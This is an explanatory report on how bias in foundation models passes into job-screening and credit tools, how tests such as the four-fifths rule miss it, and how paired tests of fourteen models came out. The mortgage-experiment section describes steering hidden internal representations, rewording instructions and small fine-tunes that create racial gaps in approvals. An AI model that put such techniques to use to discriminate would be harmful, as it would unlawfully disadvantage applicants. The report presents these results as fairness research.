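# Illegal discrimination from tools built on foundation models: how it spreads, why testing misses it and who is liable

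## From a general model to a decision about a person

A foundation model is a general AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that other companies adapt to many tasks. Software companies now use these models to build products that help employers sort job applicants, lenders assess borrowers and public bodies handle applications. Discrimination law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom covers such decisions whether a person or a program makes them. But much of that law is older than the technology, and it is easiest to apply when an employer both devises and uses a test. A tool built on a foundation model usually involves at least three organisations, and none of them sees the whole process, from training the model to rejecting an applicant.

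### One résumé, three organisations

Carol Whitlock is an invented applicant. She is 54, has supervised warehouse shifts for twenty years, and spent fourteen months out of work after back surgery. She applies for a job as a logistics coordinator at a grocery chain.

Long before that, a *model developer* trained the language model that will process her résumé. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The developer did not have logistics coordinators in mind, and it sells access to the model to thousands of customers, most of whom have nothing to do with hiring.

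One customer is a *tool vendor*, which turns the model into a résumé screener. This step is called *adaptation*, and it may take only a page of written instructions telling the model to compare the résumé with the job description and return a score from 0 to 100. The vendor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples such as past hiring decisions. It may add documents for the model to draw on, or suggest a cut-off score.

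The grocery chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the tool on real people. Its recruiters have time to read about forty applications, so they set the threshold at 70, which lets about that many through, and switch on automatic rejection for the rest. Whitlock scores 64 and gets a rejection email the same evening, without anyone at the chain having read her résumé.

| | Usually knows | Controls | Can test |
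|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and how training went | The model, its terms of use, the timing of new versions | The model's response to made-up résumés, without any employer's real applicants |
| Tool vendor | The instructions it wrote and the scores its tool produces | The adaptation, the choice of model, any default threshold | The finished tool on made-up or past résumés; selection rates by group, if customers share the data |
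| Deployer | The job, the applicants, and how the people it hired turned out | The job criteria, the threshold, whether a person reviews rejections | Selection rates among its own applicants, but not the inside of the model |

A real vendor's records show much the same split. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data for 2018 to 2022 from pymetrics, whose tools scored applicants on online games. These tools were purpose-built classifiers, not language models, but the chain had the same links. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier on the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees. The client influenced the result mainly by choosing those employees. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers treated a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend", although some clients saw finer bands. The average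 position drew 2,404 applications, far too many to review by hand. Clients also decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. The records give race for only 40.2 per cent of applicants, and a vendor can check for racial differences only among people whose race it knows.

Suppose Whitlock asks why she scored 64. The chain provides little beyond the number. The vendor can have the model generate an explanation, but it may not match how the score was computed. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

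### How widely organisations use language models for such decisions

Lenders and employers scored people by machine long before language models existed. A traditional credit scorecard takes a fixed list of fields, such as income and missed payments, and weights each by how well it predicted default on past loans. A reviewer can print that list, but a language model takes free text, and any phrase in it, such as a hobby or the name of a college, may affect the score. Most surveys count both as "AI", so their headline figures are a poor guide to the use of language models.

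The best figures on adoption come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms already used AI, up from 58 per cent in the 2022 survey. Foundation models made up 17 per cent of all the uses that firms listed. A later and more international survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found classical machine learning and generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, almost level. It covers 352 financial firms that answered between October 2025 and January 2026. Among traditional institutions, 73 per cent had adopted classical machine learning and 75 per cent generative AI; among fintechs the figures were 76 and 69 per cent. These figures can't be compared with the British 17 per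 cent to measure growth, because they are shares of firms and the British figure is a share of uses.

Neither survey measures how many lenders let a language model influence credit decisions. Cambridge Judge Business School (2026), summarising the Cambridge results, reports that 54 per cent of firms are piloting or using AI for credit risk modelling, but that figure covers AI of every kind. Customer support is a more common use, at 74 per cent, and a bank can run a chatbot on a language model while still approving loans with a scorecard. The firms volunteered for the survey and reported on themselves, so those keen on AI are probably over-represented. Even so, about two-thirds of the firms reported no monitoring for bias or discrimination.

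The nearest official figures on AI in hiring are European and indirect. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveys businesses with ten or more employees, and the share using any AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 11.8 per cent used AI to analyse written language and 8.8 per cent to generate it. Scoring résumés is only one of many uses of such analysis, so the share of EU businesses that knowingly do it must be well below 11.8 per cent. Businesses may overlook AI inside software they bought for another reason.

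American figures are much higher and come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in hiring. Only one isolates generative AI. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reports a survey by TestGorilla, a seller of pre-employment tests, in which 21 per cent of US organisations used generative AI to conduct at least initial interviews. Resume Genius (2026), counting AI of any kind, found that the share of hiring managers whose companies screen résumés with AI rose from 35 per cent in 2025 to 58 per cent in 2026. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on 1,000 US human resources staff in March 2026, gives a figure of 73 per cent for AI in hiring decisions generally. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of over 90 per cent for US employers that screen or rank applicants with an algorithm, which need not be AI in any modern sense.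 The use of AI in hiring is clearly growing, but it is unclear what share of American employers reject people on a language model's score, and 58 per cent is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

AI use by public bodies is the least well documented. The Cambridge survey includes 130 financial regulators and central banks, of which 53 per cent used classical machine learning. It also mentions AI in licensing work that involves decisions about individuals, such as screening applications and checking whether a person is fit to run a financial firm. But none of these surveys covers benefits offices, housing authorities or immigration services, whose decisions affect far more people.

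### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, as when the grocery chain's manager instructs the screener to mark down women for night-shift jobs. *Disparate impact* arises from a practice that is neutral on its face but harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. For example, the chain might deduct points from every applicant with a gap of more than a year in employment. More women than men take long breaks to care for children, so the deduction may exclude women disproportionately. For employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows such a practice only if it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt a *less discriminatory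 alternative*, another practice that serves the same need with less harm to the group.

In EU and UK law, the closest term to disparate treatment is *direct discrimination*, and the closest to disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*, but courts there apply different tests.

A *protected trait* is a characteristic on which a statute forbids discrimination. The list depends on the country and on the kind of decision.

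| Law | Protected traits |
|---|---|
| US federal employment law (Title VII, 1964, and later statutes on age, disability and genetic information) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age from 40, disability, genetic information |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974, as amended) | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer credit rights |
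| US Fair Housing Act (1968, as amended) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children in the household |
| EU employment directives (2000/43, 2000/78 and 2006/54) | Racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, sex |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation |

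The EEOC's *Select Issues* (May 2023), non-binding guidance on software and AI in hiring, interprets "sex" in Title VII to include pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity. It also applies disparate impact to combinations of traits, such as being an Asian woman.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual first check for disparate impact in American hiring is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the grocery chain, and 50 men and 35 women clear the threshold. The selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, so this result fails.

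The impact ratio depends on both the tool and the threshold. If the recruiters had set the threshold at 60 instead of 70, perhaps 80 men and 72 women would have passed, giving a ratio of 0.90 from the same scores. A vendor that reports one impact ratio for its product has assumed a threshold and a pool of applicants, and the deployer's may be different.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The EEOC's text of the Guidelines (2024) says that federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A low ratio may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. A higher ratio may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying.

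The arithmetic behind the point about numbers is short. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test that divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is conventionally significant. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women are selected, p is 0.425 and z is about 2.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to about 1.0, and a gap of that size occurs by chance quite often. With 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, but z is about 7, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Screening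 tools handle applicants in numbers like these, so the ratio alone is a weak safeguard.

A low ratio, even if statistically significant, does not prove illegality, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. Burrows says the legal question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. If the chain can show that scores above 70 predict who coordinates deliveries well, and no comparably effective method would exclude fewer women, the tool may be lawful despite its ratio of 0.70. Software makes the second condition harder to meet than it was for paper tests. The EEOC pointed out in 2023 that developing an algorithm can produce several comparably effective versions, and that an employer may be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory one.

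A ratio above 0.8 does not prove legality either. In the pymetrics records, the tools recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants across all applications, a ratio of 0.90. But people apply for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but expressly exclude duties under the federal age discrimination statute, so the chain could pass every four-fifths check while its tool rejected most applicants of Whitlock's age. An employer that deliberately rejects even one woman because she is a woman also breaks the law, whatever its ratio.

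The rule may not last. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC plans to rescind their interpretive portions but had not issued a final rule when National Law Review reported the government's timetable, which has final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the rule but leave the statute in place, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that disparate impact liability will not disappear with the Guidelines.

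### Bias and illegal discrimination

Researchers use *bias* to mean a measured difference, such as an impact ratio of 0.70. Whitlock's résumé could provide another example. If someone deleted the fourteen-month gap and the screener then scored the résumé 73 instead of 64, the nine-point difference would measure the tool's response to the gap. Discrimination in the legal sense is a conclusion that a court or tribunal reaches about a particular defendant under a particular statute, after hearing the defendant's justification. A developer can find bias in a model that no employer has used, when there is no rejected applicant and not yet anything for a court to decide.

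A gap in employment may be a *proxy* for disability, meaning a neutral-looking feature that stands in for that protected trait. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that on June 22, 2026 a US federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* refused to dismiss the claim that Workday's software violates the Americans with Disabilities Act by flagging applicants based on such gaps. Workday, one of the largest vendors of hiring software, denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. According to court filings, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period at issue. The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not establish that the software has the alleged bias or that anyone broke the law.

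Whitlock's nine points therefore raise three questions. How does a bias in a general model spread through adaptation into many vendors' tools and many employers' decisions? Why do the tests that developers, vendors and deployers run before use so often miss it? And when a rejection is illegal, is the developer, the vendor or the deployer liable?

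## How bias in a general model carries over to the tools built on it

One company trained the model behind Carol Whitlock's score of 64, another adapted it, and a third set the threshold at 70, which made her score a rejection. Bias can enter at any of these steps. It can also shrink, change direction, or disappear from a model's answers and come back later. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model that looks fair will make a fair tool.

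### Associations in the training text

A language model learns to predict words, and text about people follows patterns. If "nurse" occurs with "she" more often than with "he", a model that predicts well will pick that up. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three open models short statements such as "My friend is a nurse", had the models continue the text, and counted how many continuations described a woman or a man. Their bias score for an occupation is

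bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

so +1 means that every continuation described a woman, and −1 that every one described a man. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored −0.90 for electricians, although the prompt contained no clue to gender. Statements about diseases or birth months produced much smaller differences.

Such associations often match the labour market. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that Llama 3's stereotypes about occupations matched US employment statistics. But a stereotype that is accurate on average is still wrong about people who differ from the average, such as a female electrician.

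The model represents these associations as numbers. It turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its *internal representation*, which several dozen layers update in turn before the last layer produces an answer. Researchers can find a direction that stands for gender by comparing the lists for "she" and "he", or "woman" and "man", and then measure how far "electrician" lies along it. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the occupations furthest toward one gender inside the model were generally also the ones it most often gave that gender in its text.

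### Inferring a trait that the résumé omits

Some employers delete names, sex and nationality from résumés before anyone reads them, but a language model can still infer ethnicity and gender from other details. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for real Singaporean job advertisements and made 4,000 versions of them. Within each job, the versions had the same qualifications and differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Tamil, for example, and another volunteering at a mosque. On F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the models they tested scored 0.925 to 0.997 for identifying ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. When the researchers removed the other details one type at a time, Gemini 3 Flash still identified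 ethnicity almost perfectly. Once they removed languages too, its score fell to 0.130, no better than guessing.

An employer might respond by deleting the languages as well. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that listed English as the only language. The models still identified which of five backgrounds was intended 75.7 per cent of the time, from the descriptions of community work, activities and interests. Every model was right every time when the clues were obvious, but accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 per cent across models when the clues were faintest. A vendor's choice of model therefore matters most where the clues are hardest for a person to notice.

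A college can signal race in the same way. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés, naming an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models' interview decisions shifted in favour of candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Race was probably part of the explanation, though a college also signals other things, such as prestige. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the direction representing race inside the models, which they had derived from a separate set of examples.

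A person's way of speaking or writing can also act as a proxy. Tan and colleagues cite work by Rao and others in which models rated Indian interview transcripts below British ones because of linguistic features, although the transcripts did not state the speakers' origin. Software that applicants use can also introduce a proxy. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and several Qwen models wrote German résumés from identical qualifications under different names. In every family of models, the wording differed with the gender of the name. An applicant who uses such a tool may therefore send a résumé whose wording still indicates gender after the employer deletes the name.

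An employment gap like Whitlock's can be a proxy for disability even if the screener infers nothing about her health. None of these experiments varied employment gaps, so they did not measure this effect.

A model may also infer a trait without acting on it. In Chen and Xiao's tests, the models' suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, while Tan and colleagues report that the models they tested favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Proxies make discrimination possible even after a field is removed, but whether it happens depends on the model and the task.

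### Training to follow instructions

After the model has learned from text, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, a process called *alignment*. Commonly, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their preferences, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If those people are prejudiced, their prejudice passes into the language model. The developer can also reduce bias at this stage. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness constraints to the reward model, which significantly reduced biased answers in tests on three language models.

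Ordinary instruction training seems to change less. Sivakumar and colleagues gave each model sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and had it choose which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The average size of this gap across occupations fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in the Mistral model after instruction training, and from 30.9 to 29.5 in the Falcon model. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, as the gaps before and after training had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

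Training aimed directly at bias does better, at least on the surface. Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, and Llama's score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. But the gender direction inside the model weakened only slightly, and telling the model to describe people according to old-fashioned gender roles brought the bias back to its earlier level or higher. The improvement carried over to short reading exercises for English learners, where a polarisation score fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but bedtime stories about the same occupations were as biased as before.

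Alignment can worsen bias against some groups. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) reports that aligned models can amplify their base models' bias against transgender and nonbinary people, and that the usual benchmarks miss this because they mostly compare men with women. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) finds that a model trained to avoid the subject of race can become less able to detect when race is relevant, and more biased in its indirect associations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that a model that also reads images may internally represent a nurse of unclear gender as female and still answer "male". The base model already had this asymmetry, and alignment amplified it.

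### The transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that a biased base model makes a biased tool, which they called the *bias transfer hypothesis*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, for two tasks: identifying a person's occupation from an online biography, and flagging toxic comments. In the first task, they compared how often the tool recognised the occupations of people described as "she" and of people described as "he". They then changed the base model by adding random noise to it, removing measured bias from it, or replacing it with a version that had never been trained on general text.

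These changes made little difference to the finished tools. However much bias the researchers removed from the base model, the tool still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons. The fine-tuning data mattered far more. A 10 per cent rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's, while a large cut in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent.

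The base model still mattered, however. Balancing the number of men and women in the fine-tuning data barely helped. In the toxicity task, deleting every comment that mentioned a group reduced the bias only if the model had not been pretrained on general text. A pretrained RoBERTa flagged the single word "gay" as toxic even when the word had never appeared in the fine-tuning data. An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020), reported more encouraging results from work on the base model. An extra round of training reduced bias, and some of the benefit remained after later fine-tuning.

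A vendor that builds a screener today may only write instructions for a model instead of fine-tuning it, which leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's choices when it continued a text with its choices when it answered an explicit question, with or without worked examples. For gender, the correlation between the two sets of choices across occupations was at least 0.94. In a separate question-answering test, the lower bound was 0.98 for age, but only 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

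The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. In the largest Llama model, the average gap fell by more than half, from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, when the researchers switched to explicit questions, while the correlation stayed at 0.94 and the occupations kept their order. The study also did not show that one bias caused the other.

Instructions against bias were unreliable. Asking the smaller Llama model to avoid bias reduced the average gap only from 27.8 to 25.8 points, and asking it to review its own answers widened the gap slightly. A method that first replaced the sensitive terms with neutral placeholders cut the gap to 5.7 points, but on Mistral and Falcon the same method left the correlation at 0.93 or above.

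The results for RoBERTa and the newer models probably differ for two reasons. Fine-tuning adds data with its own biases, which in Steed and colleagues' experiments were strong enough to hide the base model's contribution. Instructions add much less, so most of the associations with women or older people in a tool built with instructions alone must come from the developer's model. The type of model may also matter. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found that internal and expressed gender stereotypes matched more closely in a chat version of Llama 2 than in BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa. The hypothesis is therefore a fairly good guide to tools that consist of a general model and a page of instructions, but a poor guide to tools that a vendor has fine-tuned heavily.

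### How fine-tuning can undo fairness

A vendor can also make a fair model biased by fine-tuning it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on examples that were all appropriate in their original setting. The rate of unacceptable answers to test questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent, because the models applied what they had learned in settings where it was not appropriate. The researchers designed their training data to test for this effect, so a typical vendor's data may do less damage. But fine-tuning seems able to make a model less fair even without such a design. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models to write computer code, which has nothing to do with demographic groups, lowered their overall fairness.

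A vendor that inspects each training example for prejudice could therefore find nothing and still ship a less fair tool. Splitting the work into steps adds another risk. For example, a screening tool might use one model to summarise each résumé and another to rank the applicants. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both steps in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. They found that summaries differed more often when the applicant's race was changed than when gender was, and that rankings shifted with both. The ranking models could be just as sensitive to changes unrelated to any demographic group, so some of the shift in rankings may be general instability.

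### Equal approvals with a racial difference inside

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) uses mortgage applications to test whether a model can treat groups equally and still carry a bias that affects decisions. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England employees, who present the views as their own. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which was associated with White Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 48 layers, had to approve or deny each application.

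The model approved 27.27 per cent of applicants with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name, so the model was fair by the usual standard for paired tests.

The researchers then looked at the internal representation at the point where the model was about to answer. For each layer l, they calculated a *mean difference vector*:

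μ(l) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ Bᵢ(l) − Wᵢ(l) ]

Here Bᵢ(l) is the list of numbers for the application in pair i with the Black-associated name, Wᵢ(l) is the list for its twin, and N is the number of pairs. The two applications are otherwise identical, so subtracting one list from the other largely cancels out the financial details. Averaging over many names also reduces the quirks of particular ones, leaving the systematic difference between the two sets. The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last, so the racial difference was largely removed just before the model answered.

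To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it back in a much stronger form:

h′(l) = h(l) + d · α · μ(l)

In this formula, h(l) is the original representation, α sets the strength of the push, up to 40, and d is +1 to push toward the Black-associated average or −1 to push toward the White-associated one. The researchers used 100 randomly chosen pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names. At the highest strength, pushing these 32 toward the Black-associated average in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. The same push in later layers had little effect. However, inserting the difference from those later layers at layer 24 worked even at lower strengths, so the later layers still contained the information but no longer responded to it.

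The effect was asymmetric. Pushing denied applicants with Black-associated names toward the White-associated average rarely got them approved, and the other combinations also did little. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, also approved both groups equally, but its asymmetry ran the opposite way, with decisions changing most easily for applicants with Black-associated names. Llama 3.1 showed no reliable reversals, because pushing made its answers incoherent. Equal approval rates therefore did not show which group's decisions were easier to change in a particular model.

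Less invasive changes also produced bias. An automated search for new wordings of the instructions found some that created a racial gap in approvals, although they did not tell the model to discriminate. Across four runs, the largest gap was between approval rates of 37.6 per cent for applicants with White-associated names and 10.0 per cent for the others; the smallest was between 19.6 and 17.8 per cent. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters also had a strong effect, but in that test the researchers deliberately trained the model to deny applicants with Black-associated names. They could presumably have trained it just as well to deny applicants with any other names, so the result shows how easily a vendor could remove a safeguard, but is little evidence of hidden racial bias.

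### Amplified bias and ordinary use

The strongest push in the experiment multiplied the model's internal racial difference by 40, which no lender does. In Gemma 3 the difference was about 1 per cent of the size of the whole representation, so that push amounted to roughly 40 per cent of it, and a change that large might disrupt any decision. Tripathy and Buckmann tested for this with a placebo, a difference vector between names from the same racial group. It reversed far fewer decisions, but the placebo vectors were also shorter and so gave a weaker push. An equally strong push the other way had little effect on approved applicants with Black-associated names, which is better evidence that direction matters. Even so, the experiment shows only what the model could do. Without intervention, the racial gap in approvals was about a seventh of a percentage point.

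Experiments that remove the internal difference avoid the problem because they don't amplify anything. When Bouchouchi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from Llama before any extra fine-tuning, its polarisation score for occupations fell from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model had been using that direction to write ordinary sentences.

Karvonen and Marks did something similar for hiring. They first gave several models résumés with different names and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. Then they added the kind of detail a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With material from Meta's page, the gap in interview rates in one Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, even though the instruction against discrimination was still there. To remove the gap, they shifted each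 internal representation v to a neutral point:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

The vector u is the direction for race or gender, v · u measures how far the representation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After this step, an application's representation is at the midpoint along u, whatever name is on the application. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every open model tested, and usually below 1. In settings that had shown no bias, the overall share of accepted candidates changed by at most 1.8 points.

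These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the reverse of what the stereotypes in the training text suggest. Overcorrection during alignment is a possible cause, but Karvonen and Marks did not test it. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made no real difference. The study dates from 2025, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to current products. Still, the results answer much of the objection to Tripathy and Buckmann, because they show that hidden differences can affect decisions under realistic instructions without amplification. The mortgage experiment does not show how often that happens or whom it hurts.

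### The deployer's threshold

The grocery chain doesn't change the model, but its threshold can turn a small bias in scores into a large relative difference in pass rates. Suppose that men's scores average 60 and women's 58, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. At a threshold of 60, 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. At 75, the figures are 6.7 and 4.5 per cent, and the ratio drops to 0.67, which fails the rule even though the gap in average scores is still two points.

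An employer's selectivity can also change the scores themselves if it is written into the model's instructions. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, the leading commercial models showed no measurable racial gap when they had to explain their reasoning before deciding. The gap returned when the instructions said to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. The written explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who read them would not have noticed the bias. The test changed an instruction rather than a numerical cut-off, but many vendors let employers describe what they want in words, so an employer could create this problem without knowing it.

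### Who can introduce or remove bias

| Stage | Who controls it | How bias can enter or return | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Model developer | The model learns which groups go with which occupations or words | Change the data or edit the model's internal directions |
| Training to follow instructions | Model developer | People's preferences are skewed, or training hides an association without removing it | Build fairness into the reward model; fine-tune against bias on realistic tasks |
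| Fine-tuning and instructions | Tool vendor | Past decisions are biased, harmless data has side effects, or added context revives a hidden association | Choose better data or another model; edit internal directions if it has access to them |
| Job criteria and threshold | Deployer | A strict cut-off enlarges a small gap, or a criterion acts as a proxy | Change the criteria, the description of the job or the threshold |

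A vendor can edit internal directions only if it has a copy of the model, as with Gemma or Llama. A vendor that pays for access to a closed model can change the instructions it gives the model or switch supplier, but it must rely on the developer to fix the model itself. The developer can't see a grocery chain's threshold or a vendor's fine-tuning data, either of which could undo its fixes. When the developer releases a new version, the bias may change direction even if the vendor's instructions stay the same, as it did between Gemma and Qwen.

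## What tests of language models as job screeners have found

Most of the evidence on how language models screen job applicants comes from experiments with invented candidates, in which the gaps between groups are usually a few percentage points or less. The direction of these gaps has changed. In one comparison of fourteen models, the only one from 2023 favoured White and male names, while the later ones either showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female names. The small averages are only partly reassuring, because more realistic instructions have produced larger gaps and researchers have tested for bias by race and gender far more often than for bias by age or disability.

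### The paired test and its human baseline

In a *paired test*, a researcher submits applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected trait, usually the name. If applications headed "Emily" get more interviews than the same applications headed "Lakisha", the name must be the reason. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that applications with White-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names in Boston and Chicago.

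The usual baseline today is a much larger experiment from 2022, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women did equally well on average because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, applicants over forty were 0.6 points less likely to hear back.

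Paired tests are better at detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact. If a screener deducts points for a gap in employment, both applications in a pair lose the same points, so the test shows no difference. The deduction could still exclude far more women than men among real applicants, and measuring that effect requires data on those applicants, such as the pymetrics records.

### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

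Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on language models. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings from companies like those in the 2022 experiment and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the candidate a phone interview. They set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which removes most random variation. To test for gender bias, they compared 48,048 pairs in thirteen of the models.

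The table lists the models roughly in order of release. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names. Brackets mark gaps that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Model | Callback rate in the race test (%) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
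| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58 | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
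| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

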